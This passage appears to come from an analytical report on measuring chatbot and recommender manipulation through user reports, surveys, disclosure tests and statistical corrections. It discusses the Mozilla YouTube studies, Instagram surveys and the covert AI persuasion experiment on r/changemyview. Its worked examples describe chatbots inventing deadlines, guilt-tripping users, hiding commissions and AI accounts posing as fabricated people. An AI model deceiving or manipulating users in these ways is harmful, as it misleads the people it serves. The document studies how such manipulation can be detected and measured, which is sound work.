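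This comparison is stronger evidence than the 71%, but it doesn't show that the algorithm caused the extra regrets. People who search for a video usually have some idea of what they will get, and may blame themselves if they dislike it. The volunteers had installed a tool from an organisation campaigning against YouTube's recommendations, so they may have been quicker to report a video that YouTube had suggested. A difference in reporting alone could produce the published rates, for example if volunteers regretted 48 of every 10,000 videos in both groups but reported 29% of the regretted recommendations and 20% of the regretted search results.

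People also follow links and visit channels directly, so search is only one alternative to recommendations. Mozilla reports 11.0 regrets per 10,000 videos in countries where English is the main language and 17.5 in other countries. The average for all videos probably lies between those figures, and so does the rate for recommendations. The published numbers therefore don't show that people regretted recommended videos more often than videos in general.

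### When does a silent volunteer stop counting?

Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's videos after 56 days without a report, to account for people who installed the extension and then forgot about it. Someone who watched ten videos a day for 300 days and never reported one would add 560 videos to the denominator instead of 3,000. A single report on the last day would have made all 3,000 count.

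There is a case for the rule, because 91% of the volunteers who reported anything did so within 56 days of installing the extension. But a volunteer who is silent on day 100 may have lost interest in the project, or may simply have seen nothing to regret. By excluding the later videos, Mozilla assumed that the first explanation was usually right, which made the regret rates higher. The rule matters less for the comparison between recommendations and searches, because it shrinks both denominators. (The researchers also excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, since the next most active had filed 65.)

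Mozilla's volunteers probably left many objectionable videos unreported. YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. If research assistants would have objected to 12.2% of the reported videos, the volunteers reported only one or two objectionable videos for every 10,000 they watched. Unless the volunteers saw far fewer such videos than other people, or the assistants were much more lenient than YouTube, the volunteers left roughly nine in ten unreported. Mozilla's regret rate for recommendations was no higher than YouTube's figure, and Mozilla treats this as some support for its concept of regret. That seems too generous, because the two figures mostly count different videos.

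### Did pressing a button change anything?

A later study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), tested whether YouTube acted on negative feedback. A new version of the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla explained while the study was running that the researchers randomly assigned each volunteer a button that either sent one of YouTube's four kinds of negative feedback or did nothing. The inactive button was a placebo that showed what YouTube would have recommended without feedback, a comparison the 2021 study lacked.

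Between December 2021 and June 2022, the 22,722 volunteers received about 568 million recommendations. The researchers counted a later recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video that the volunteer had rejected. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model trained partly on their answers assessed the rest. Tubefilter (2022) reported these rates of bad recommendations:

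| What the button told YouTube | Bad recommendations |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the placebo) | 39% |
| The user disliked the video | 35% |
| The user was not interested | 35% |
| Remove the video from the user's watch history | 28% |
| Don't recommend the channel | 22% |

MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that controls for giving YouTube an instruction worked better than those for expressing a feeling. Blocking a channel prevented 43% of bad recommendations, while a dislike prevented about a tenth, according to the figures in the table.

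Whether the buttons failed depends on their purpose. A YouTube spokeswoman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, said the buttons were not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. Someone who dislikes one badly made cooking video may still want other cooking videos. Mozilla concedes that one piece of negative feedback need not remove a topic for good. The random assignment shows that the buttons had different effects, but the researchers had to decide what users meant by pressing them.

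In this study, 6,147 people rejected at least one video. They made up 27% of the volunteers, or about a third of the five-sixths who had a button. Only 4% reported a regret in the earlier study, but the two groups had different tasks, and the new button needed only one click and offered something in return. People may use such controls less once they suspect that nothing happens. More than a third of the users surveyed felt YouTube's controls made no difference, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube’s User Controls are Ineffective*. Negative feedback could therefore fall because people have given up on the button, even if they are no happier with what they see.

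### What Instagram learned by asking

Arturo Bejar ran Facebook's user-protection group from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee about figures he had sent to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021. In surveys, 51% of users said they had had a bad experience on Instagram in the past week. Of those, 1% had reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed. Out of every million users, that means 510,000 had a bad experience, about 5,100 reported it and roughly 100 got the content removed.

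The figure of 51% probably comes from Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. Instagram surveyed a random sample of users in the summer of 2021, according to slides filed with a US court (Instagram, 2024). The sample was almost 240,000 people, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The survey covered 22 problems, but each person answered questions about only five, chosen at random. Of those who answered, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the past week.

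The problems ranged from unwanted sexual advances and bullying to too many adverts, app crashes and posts that too few people saw. Some of these, such as crashes, involved no offending post to report, so the 1% understates how often people report harmful content. However, the 51.6% would have been higher if the survey had asked everyone about all 22 problems, because some people had only problems they weren't asked about.

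Many users responded to a bad experience without reporting it. The most common reaction was to block or mute the account responsible, and the next most common was to close Instagram. The company could see that someone had blocked an account, but as Bejar points out, people may block a predator or just an annoying friend, so the company could learn little from a block without knowing the reason for it.

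Instagram already had user reports, app-store reviews and interviews, but its researchers said they wanted a survey because those sources reached different people in different ways and were hard to compare. They also sent the survey to a holdout group of users who had not received the changes made by Instagram's well-being teams that half-year. People who had received the changes were less likely to say they had seen disturbing violence or had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about their data. Instagram could not have used complaint totals to separate those effects from everything else that changed on the app in the same months.

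Surveys also have problems. Bejar wrote in his email that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, but the research team later revised this to 13%. He also wrote that 21.8% had been bullied, but the slides show 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls. The survey asked for people's ages last, so the researchers knew the ages of only the 67.5% who finished it.

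Bejar's earlier work at Facebook also showed that a form's design affects how many people complete it. When his team first gave 13- and 14-year-olds tools for dealing with bullying, 11% of them completed the series of questions. After the team rewrote it in language developed with teenagers and offered help for more kinds of problem, 82% completed it, even though it had more steps. In half of the incidents that teenagers called most intense, the post looked harmless to outside observers, so a reviewer who saw only the text would have missed them. An annotator might likewise miss a guilt trip in Dana's transcript.

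Bejar recommends that regulators make social media companies run continuous random surveys and publish the results every quarter. Tech Policy Press interviewed him and the computer scientist Laura Edelson, who both helped produce a later assessment of Instagram's record on protecting teenagers.

### Inferring value from a rare signal

A platform can't survey everyone about everything, but it records an enormous number of clicks. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) proposed a way to infer from behaviour such as clicks whether people value what a platform shows them. They tested it on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users.

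Whether a user values a notification is a hidden variable, *V*, equal to 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. Twitter can see whether she opens the notification, replies or watches a video. A few users also press a button labelled "See less often". The researchers used this button as an anchor, an explicit signal of *V*, by assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified example shows how the anchor gives meaning to the other behaviours. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, people don't value 500 of them, and 20 people press the button. By assumption, all 20 presses are among the 500, so people press it on 4% of the notifications that they don't value. Now suppose 100 people reply to a notification and one of them also presses the button. If people who reply are as likely as anyone else to press it when they don't value a notification, then

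share who don't value it = share who press ÷ 4% = 1% ÷ 4% = 25%

So the other 75% probably do value it, and a reply is evidence of value. The method repeats this for each behaviour and combination of behaviours, so engineers don't have to guess how much a reply should count compared with a click.

The calculation depends on the 4% being right for people who reply. More generally, a person's other behaviours must not themselves change how likely she is to press the button, unless the model accounts for the connection. Milli and colleagues found that this assumption could fail badly. People were more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they then knew what was in it.

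Suppose that 3 of 100 people who open a notification press the button. Dividing 3% by 4%, the overall press rate for unwanted notifications, suggests that 75% of them don't value it. But if people who open an unwanted notification press the button 8% of the time, the correct figure is 37.5%. An analyst who used the 4% rate would conclude that opening a notification is a sign of not valuing it. If 5 of the 100 pressed the button, the same mistake would give an impossible figure of 125%.

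The results were similar with the real data. A version of the model that treated all the behaviours as unrelated, apart from their link to value, gave negative probabilities for almost everything. A better version, which still left out the connection between viewing a notification and pressing the button, estimated a 32% chance that someone valued a notification she had clicked on. Including the connection raised that estimate to 65% and the estimate for a reply from 57% to 93%.

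To include that connection, the researchers had to estimate how often people click on things they don't value. They compared notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, and assumed that people valued none of the first group and half of the second. They describe this as a rough method. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, for instance, people might click on its choices more often without valuing them more.

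They also assumed that people value half of all notifications, which they say matters little for ranking them. It matters a lot for estimating a rate. In the example, if people fail to value only 200 of the 1,000 notifications, the 4% becomes 10%, and the share of replies from people who don't value the notification falls from 25% to 10%. A provider would therefore have to assume roughly how common manipulation is before using this method to estimate it.

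Choosing an anchor for manipulation would be harder still. Complaints of manipulation are a flawed anchor because unlucky users also make them, and because the chance that a manipulated user complains depends on the tactic. In the earlier example, a chatbot's guilt trips produced 12 reports from 100 users, while its omissions misled 1,000 users and produced 5. An analyst who applied the same 12% reporting rate to omissions would estimate about 42 victims instead of 1,000.

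Milli and colleagues considered anchoring on favourites, Twitter's equivalent of a like, but rejected the idea because people also use favourites to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They recommended asking users why they press a button before deciding what pressing it means. They checked that the model's results were internally plausible but did not test them against users' survey answers.

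### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues later asked Twitter users directly, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm had selected and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely someone was to engage with them, for example by replying. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

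Overall, people liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility toward the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with tweets in chronological order. Users' answers about political tweets suggest that this extra time doesn't show the algorithm served them well.

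Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want content that flatters their group, just as Claude's users often gave a thumbs up to conversations that confirmed a false belief.

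The re-ranking was simulated with about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had already picked. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They answered straight after reading, so the study measured what they wanted at that moment and could not show what they would later regret.

### From videos to conversations

For chatbots, the Instagram survey is a better model than the RegretsReporter extension. A provider could pick conversations at random and ask the users about them a few weeks later, which would also reach people who noticed a problem but didn't report it. It could ask a holdout group the same questions.

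The provider would also need to account for the mix of conversations, which can change the overall complaint rate. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations about personal problems in March, which lead to 200 complaints, and 100,000 about programming, which lead to 20. The complaint rate is 0.11%. In April the number of programming conversations triples, and everything else stays the same. There are now 260 complaints about 400,000 conversations, a rate of 0.065%. The rate has fallen by about 40%, although the chatbot treats people exactly as it did before. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of conversation would show that neither rate had changed.

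What people regretted in these studies is less useful as a guide to manipulation. Someone who reports a gory video is objecting to its content and may have no view about how YouTube got her to watch it. A few of Mozilla's volunteers came closer to objecting to the influence itself. One, who mostly watched videos about wilderness survival, complained that YouTube kept recommending extreme right-wing channels. But even this volunteer was objecting to unwanted suggestions and had apparently not been persuaded by them.

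Misinformation was the most common category among the reported videos that research assistants thought YouTube should not host or recommend. The volunteers who reported a video about election fraud presumably recognised it as false or at least suspicious. A viewer who believed it would have had little reason to regret watching it, so the people these videos persuaded are probably missing from the data.

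## What does consent withdrawn after the fact show?

Suppose the budgeting app's company tells Dana that the midnight deadline was false and offers to cancel her plan and refund her payments. If she accepts, she is withdrawing her consent now that she knows the facts. Researchers can run the same test on a belief, or on someone's participation in a study. They reveal what the system hid, such as its goal, its sponsor or its tactics, and ask whether the person still holds the belief or still agrees to take part.

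This disclosure test is more specific to manipulation than a question about regret. An investor who lost money on honest advice may well regret following it, but there is nothing to disclose to her. The test can also be run before the outcome of the choice is known, so luck has less effect on the answer. It also includes people who noticed nothing wrong, because the company contacts them.

However, the test can't be used to discover manipulation, because someone has to find the deception before disclosing it. Experiments that vary a tactic have the same limit. At best, the test shows whether a known deception mattered to the people it was used on.

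### Why Dana might take the refund

If Dana accepts the refund, she may have any of these reasons:

- She subscribed only because of the deadline.
- She would have subscribed anyway, but she won't pay a company that lied to her.
- She had been meaning to cancel for weeks, and the letter made it easy.
- The letter makes her doubt other things the chatbot told her, including its accurate figures about her late fees.

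Only the first means that the lie changed her choice. The second is still a good reason to cancel, and Dana could truthfully say that she would never have subscribed if she had known. But a customer who would have refused out of anger if she had known the chatbot was lying might still have subscribed if it had not lied. Dana's withdrawal is evidence about what she would have done if she had known about the lie, whereas the lie's effect depends on what she would have done without it.

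People who withdraw consent because they discover a hidden incentive can end up worse off. Suppose a chatbot recommends the savings account with the best available rate and earns a hidden commission on it. Some customers will close the account when they learn about the commission, even though the advice was good and the commission may not have influenced it.

Whether someone should keep a belief after learning that an AI argued for it depends on why she holds it. If an argument about teachers' pay convinced her, the argument is as sound as it was before she learned that an AI wrote it. But if she was convinced because the writer claimed to have taught for twenty years, she has lost her reason for the belief.

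### Beliefs that outlive their basis

People may stand by a belief because the influence has lasted. The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard. They showed students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked which note in each pair was genuine. They then gave the students scores fixed in advance, telling some that they had got 24 right and others only 10.

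The experimenters then explained that they had invented the scores without regard to anyone's performance. When the students estimated how well they had really done, those given the high score still gave higher estimates than those given the low one. In a second experiment, observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, still had similar false impressions of the students.

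One explanation is that people think of their own reasons to believe what they have been told, and keep those reasons after the original evidence is discredited. Suppose a chatbot invents a statistic to convince a woman that her bank is unsafe. While she believes it, she remembers a long queue at her branch and a worrying news story. After she learns that the statistic was false, she still remembers the queue and the news story, so she says she stands by her decision to move her money. An assessor who took her answer as proof that the chatbot hadn't manipulated her would wrongly conclude that the invented statistic had no effect.

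Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller explanation, which described how impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the students' false impressions of themselves. A refusal to withdraw consent is therefore better evidence after a full explanation than after a brief notice, though a forceful explanation may also push people towards the answer they think the researcher wants.

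The researchers could recognise perseverance because they had assigned the scores at random. The two groups should have given the same estimates on average once they knew the scores were false, so the remaining gap had to come from those scores. Nobody can make that comparison for a single user, who may have kept her belief for good independent reasons. If she has used a companion app for a year, the earlier circularity objection also applies, because the app may have shaped the values by which she judges the disclosure.

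### What deceived participants do

Researchers who deceive participants usually explain the deception afterwards, and many offer to delete the participants' data. This produces plenty of disclosure tests, but most of them are poor.

For *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers gave participants language models instructed to lean Republican, lean Democratic or stay neutral. At the end, they revealed this and offered to remove participants' data, but nobody accepted. This doesn't show that participants stood by their opinions, because someone could resent the slanted model, doubt everything it told her and still be glad to help the research.

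Withdrawing can also cost participants money. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants learned that the predictions they had seen about their behaviour were random. They could then withdraw, but were told they might lose any bonus they had earned. If few people withdraw on those terms, that may be because they want to keep the bonus.

Some researchers correct the false claims as well as revealing the deception. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), everyone whom the AI had urged towards a conspiracy theory received a structured correction. This is responsible, but it complicates the test. If people believe the theory less afterwards, the new counterarguments may be the cause, rather than any objection to the original influence.

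Timing also matters, because someone who has forgotten an exchange can hardly say whether it influenced her. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave awards to Reddit users, and the researchers ruled out contacting the users individually because they were unlikely to remember the interaction. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) dealt with a related problem, that learning about the chatbot's strategies could affect participants' memories of the conversation. Interviewers first recorded how participants understood the conversation, then revealed the strategies in stages.

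### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known disclosure of covert AI persuasion took place on Reddit in April 2025. On the forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the models saw only the post. For the second, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from her last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas.

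Members did not know that they were in an experiment, that an AI was writing to them or that it might have a profile of them. Some accounts also invented a life story, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as the moderators reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found first-person claims to an identity in 42.9% of the 1,532 comments later released. The researchers also falsely told the model in their prompt that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

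According to the draft, members never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. The outrage began only on 26 April, when the moderators told them about the experiment. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to block publication. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, said the experiment had left him feeling violated (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

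The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards the university warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, though its ethics commission had called the risks minimal. The researchers decided not to publish.

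The reaction is strong evidence that many members would have refused to take part, but much weaker evidence about whether the AI improperly changed anyone's mind, because most objectors were probably onlookers. The researchers analysed 478 posts, and the three kinds of reply earned deltas at rates of 17%, 18% and 9%. If the groups were about equal in size, the replies earned roughly 70 deltas in total, while the moderators' announcement drew some 1,500 comments.

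None of the parties appears to have systematically asked the posters who awarded those 70 deltas, who were best placed to say whether their views had lasted. Some may have been furious about the deception but still convinced by the argument. Others may never have seen the announcement. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that participants in such a study should get an explanation as soon as possible and a chance to opt out of having their data used. The researchers could have also asked these posters whether they still held their new views, and asked the same of posters who had given deltas to human replies.

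The deltas are also uncertain evidence of persuasion. Human replies earned them only 3% of the time, but that figure covers every direct reply, however careless, while a model picked each AI reply as the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because the posts were later deleted. If people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to 7%, though the human rate might need a similar correction.

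### Fourteen days to change your mind

Consumer law has long let people reverse some purchases, partly to protect them from high-pressure selling. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (2011), buyers have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online, by phone or on the doorstep, without giving a reason. In the United States, the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule gives people three business days to cancel certain sales made in their homes or at temporary locations. It does not cover purchases made entirely online, so Dana could not use it.

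A cooling-off period gives pressure time to wear off, but it gives the customer no new information, so someone who believes a lie on the first day will usually still believe it on the fourteenth. European law extends the period by up to twelve months if the seller fails to mention the right to withdraw, which is the closest it comes to a disclosure test.

People use these rights for many reasons besides having been manipulated. Online shoppers in Europe, for example, routinely return clothes that don't fit. In other markets, few customers use the rights at all, according to businesses that the American law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014). Cancellations were more common where the business told customers about the right aloud as well as in writing, which suggests that some customers who were told only in writing had not taken in the notice.

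Low use of the right to cancel is therefore weak evidence of satisfaction. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 customers would like to cancel, 40% of them know that they can, and half of those cancel in time. Only 40 people cancel. The seller can say that 96% of customers kept their purchase, although 20% wanted to cancel. All 200 wanted to cancel without having learned of anything the seller had hidden.

The number of withdrawals also depends on how easy it is to withdraw. A 2023 amendment requires online sellers in the EU to offer a withdrawal button from June 2026, which may increase withdrawals, just as a better complaint form can increase complaints.

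### Disclosure with a comparison group

A better test would separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of an easy way out. Suppose the budgeting company finds that its chatbot gave the false deadline to 2,000 recent subscribers. It offers all of them one-click cancellation with a full refund. In the same message, it tells a random half that the deadline was false. It tells the other half a week later, because it would be wrong to keep the truth from them for long, and renews the offer then.

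The company also writes to 2,000 customers who had subscribed before the chatbot began inventing deadlines. They receive the same offer, and a random half of them learn what the chatbot later told other people. The results might look like this:

| Share who cancel within a week | Offer only | Offer and disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who heard the false deadline | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
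| Customers who subscribed earlier | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

Of every 30 informed customers who cancel in the first row, about 12 would have accepted the offer without the disclosure. The earlier subscribers never heard the lie, so the 8-point rise among them must come from anger or lost trust. If anger or lost trust also accounts for 8 points among the deceived customers, the remaining 10 points or so come from people who cancelled because the deadline had been part of their reason for subscribing. That estimate of 10 points may be too high, since people probably get angrier about a lie told to them than about one told to strangers.

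The figure may also be too low. Suppose the company had released its filter against false deadlines in stages too, and learned that the deadlines caused 25 of every 100 subscriptions. The disclosure would then have undone at most about 10 of those 25. The other customers may have grown to like the plan, convinced themselves they had wanted it all along, or never opened the message.

### Exposing the tactics as they happen

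Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, except that the main disclosure took place during the conversation. They had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, adapted from the PUPPET study, secretly steered them towards a harmful goal, such as making high-risk financial decisions.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click to see the phrase that used the tactic, the tactic's name and the hidden incentive it might serve. At the end of the conversation, everyone rated their belief again and evaluated the advice. The researchers then revealed the hidden goal to both groups and asked about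 the advice a second time.

| Average rating | Chatbot alone | Chatbot with DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief towards the chatbot's goal (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Plans to act on the advice, before the reveal (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |
| Plans to act on the advice, after the reveal (1–7) | 3.63 | 2.81 |
| Finds the advice biased, before the reveal (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Finds the advice biased, after the reveal (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.85 |

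The first row is good evidence that exposing the tactics reduced their influence, because the researchers assigned the interface at random. Even so, people who saw the tags questioned or criticised the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages.

It is less clear that people were responding to the manipulation itself. Every participant talked to the manipulative chatbot, so we don't know how the same warnings would have affected people talking to an honest one. If false warnings about an honest chatbot also cut belief change by 12 points, the result would measure how easily people can be made suspicious. An experiment could test this by adding honest chatbots, with and without the warnings.

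The late reveal is more like the letter to Dana. After it, people who had talked to the chatbot without warnings were less inclined to act on its advice, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. But no group rated the advice twice without hearing the reveal, so part of the drop could have come from people being asked again or guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

Even after the reveal, the unwarned group was more willing to follow the advice than the warned group (3.63 compared with 2.81). One would expect this if some of the influence persisted after it was revealed, as the effect of the false scores did in 1975. However, the warned group had also received a much more detailed explanation and had often argued with the chatbot, which was instructed to back off when people resisted, so the two groups were judging different conversations.

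The chatbot named its tactic in a hidden plan before writing each reply, and the tags DISARM displayed came from that plan, which an outsider would not have. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics and incentives from the text of 100 replies, their agreement was moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. A provider with only the transcripts might therefore struggle to decide what to disclose.

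Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate their beliefs again after the reveal, so the experiment can't show how much of the 15-point change would have remained. Another rating would have shown this, provided that a comparison group gave the same rating before hearing the truth.

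## How far do noise, delay and missing reports distort the labels?

Before a company knows of any deception to disclose, it may have little evidence except user reports. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, 1,000 of them manipulative. Suppose 5% of the manipulated users report it, and 0.2% of all other users report manipulation, perhaps because honest advice turned out badly.

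| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Not manipulative | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,048 | 997,952 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2.4% of the reports are correct, and the company receives no report of 95% of the manipulative conversations. If it labelled every conversation by whether someone had reported it, 99.7% of the labels would be right. That is less accurate than labelling every conversation as not manipulative, which would be right 99.9% of the time.

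Persuading more victims to report would have a limited effect, because even if all 1,000 did, two thirds of the reports would still be false. If only 5% of victims reported, the share of other users who complain by mistake would have to fall to about one in 20,000 for false reports to make up half of the total.

### Working back to the true rate

The total number of reports could still be informative even though most individual reports are wrong. Let π be the true share of conversations that are manipulative. Let *c* be the share of manipulated users who report it, which is the signal's sensitivity, and *f* the share of other users who report by mistake, which is one minus its specificity. The share of all conversations that someone reports, *r*, is then the sum of the true and false reports:

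*r* = *c*π + *f*(1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives *r* = *f* + (*c* − *f*)π. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *c* − *f* gives the true rate:

π = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978, and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, *r* is 0.2048%, so the formula gives 0.0048% ÷ 4.8% = 0.1%, the correct answer. But the company has to know *f* almost exactly:

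| False-report rate the company assumes | Estimated share that is manipulative | Estimated number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 0.31% | 3,077 |
| 0.20% (correct) | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 0.21% | −0.11% | −1,086 |

If the false-report rate is wrong by one twentieth, the estimate either triples or becomes negative, depending on the direction of the error. Errors in *c* change the estimate less. If the company assumed that 10% of manipulated users reported the manipulation, instead of 5%, its estimate would fall by about half.

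The formula is so sensitive to error here because manipulation is rare. The company would expect 2,000 false reports if no conversations were manipulative. It received 2,048, so its estimate depends on the surplus of 48. Lowering the assumed false-report rate to 0.19% raises that surplus to 148. The formula then divides the surplus by 4.8%, which multiplies any error in it by about 21.

Chance alone could hide a surplus of 48. The number of false reports would vary from month to month by around 45 in either direction, so even a company that knew both rates perfectly would get a 95% interval from below zero to about 2,850 manipulative conversations. Measuring *f* precisely enough is also impractical, because to keep errors in *f* from moving the estimate by more than half, the company would need to count the complaints about some 13 million conversations that it already knew to be innocent.

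The same formula works well for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate what share of add-on skills for AI agents had security vulnerabilities. An automated check flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a validation set, the check caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones, so the corrected estimate was 26.5%. Changing the false-positive rate by a twentieth of its value would move that estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

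### When the correction goes wrong

A negative share is impossible, so replacing a single negative estimate with zero is reasonable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. But if the company does this every month, the average over many months will be biased upward, because the company raises the negative estimates and keeps the ones that are too high. A chatbot that never manipulated anyone would appear to have about 370 manipulative conversations a month. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found the same bias in simulated surveys of rare infections with tests of low specificity.

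The correction also assumes that *c* and *f* stay constant. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about manipulative chatbots, and the share of other users who report by mistake rises from 0.2% to 0.25%. The company gets about 500 extra false reports. If it keeps using the old rate, its estimate rises from 1,000 manipulative conversations to about 11,400, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

An absence of reports is hard to interpret too. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, points out that no correction can recover the true rate when the judge flags nothing. A small company with 10 manipulative conversations out of 500 would have twenty times the rate in the main example. If its users had the same reporting habits, it would still have about a one in five chance of receiving no reports.

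A company with transcripts can avoid the fragile subtraction by reading the 2,048 reported conversations. If its assessors make no mistakes, they will confirm 50, and dividing by 5% gives 1,000. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the false reports, they will add about 40, and the estimate will rise to 1,800. A second assessor can reduce this error by checking the confirmed cases.

This method replaces the users' judgements with process-based labels, but the company still has to know that 5% of manipulated users report it. To learn this, it has to identify manipulated users who didn't report, for instance by reading a random sample of unreported conversations. It could expect about nine or ten in every 10,000 to be manipulative. But a company that can identify them reliably could estimate the rate of manipulation from a random sample of all conversations, without using reports.

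### Can a detector learn from reports alone?

A company could use reports to train a detector that finds similar conversations, instead of counting the reports. But an unreported conversation may be innocent or manipulative. Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled examples.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to train a classifier without labelled negative examples, under certain conditions. They were trying to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. The database provided positive examples, but nobody had compiled a list of proteins that did not belong.

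Applied to chatbots, their method begins by training a model to predict whether someone will report a conversation. Let *x* be everything the model can see about the conversation. If only manipulated users report, and each is equally likely to do so, then

P(reported | *x*) = P(manipulative | *x*) × *c*

and therefore

P(manipulative | *x*) = P(reported | *x*) ÷ *c*

The Twitter notification study used the same division. The company can still rank conversations by how suspicious they are without knowing *c*, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

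Elkan and Noto also estimate *c* by setting aside some labelled examples and averaging the model's predicted probabilities that they were labelled. In a simulation where 20% of the positive examples had labels, the estimate was 19.3%. The method is accurate only if the examples are unmistakably positive. If half of the conversations that look like the reported ones are innocent, it will estimate *c* at half its true value and double the estimated amount of manipulation.

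The method also assumes that no reports are false, which is far from true in the example. A company that treated all 2,048 reports as genuine and divided by 5% would conclude that about 41,000 conversations were manipulative, about 41 times the true number.

Even if assessors removed every false report, the remaining reports would not be a random sample of manipulated users, because crude tactics are easier to notice than skilful ones. This violates Elkan and Noto's assumption that labelled cases are "selected completely at random" from all positive cases.

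Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations involve a crude tactic, which 15% of users report, and 700 involve a skilful one, which about 0.7% report. That produces 45 and 5 reports, so the overall rate is still 5%. Suppose also that the model can tell both tactics apart from innocent conversations. It gives each reported crude conversation a 15% chance of a report and each skilful one 0.7%. The average over the 50 reported cases is 13.6%, so the company takes that as *c*. It then makes two mistakes:

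- It estimates that there are 50 ÷ 13.6%, or about 370, manipulative conversations instead of 1,000.
- It gives each skilful conversation a 5% chance of being manipulative, although all 700 are.

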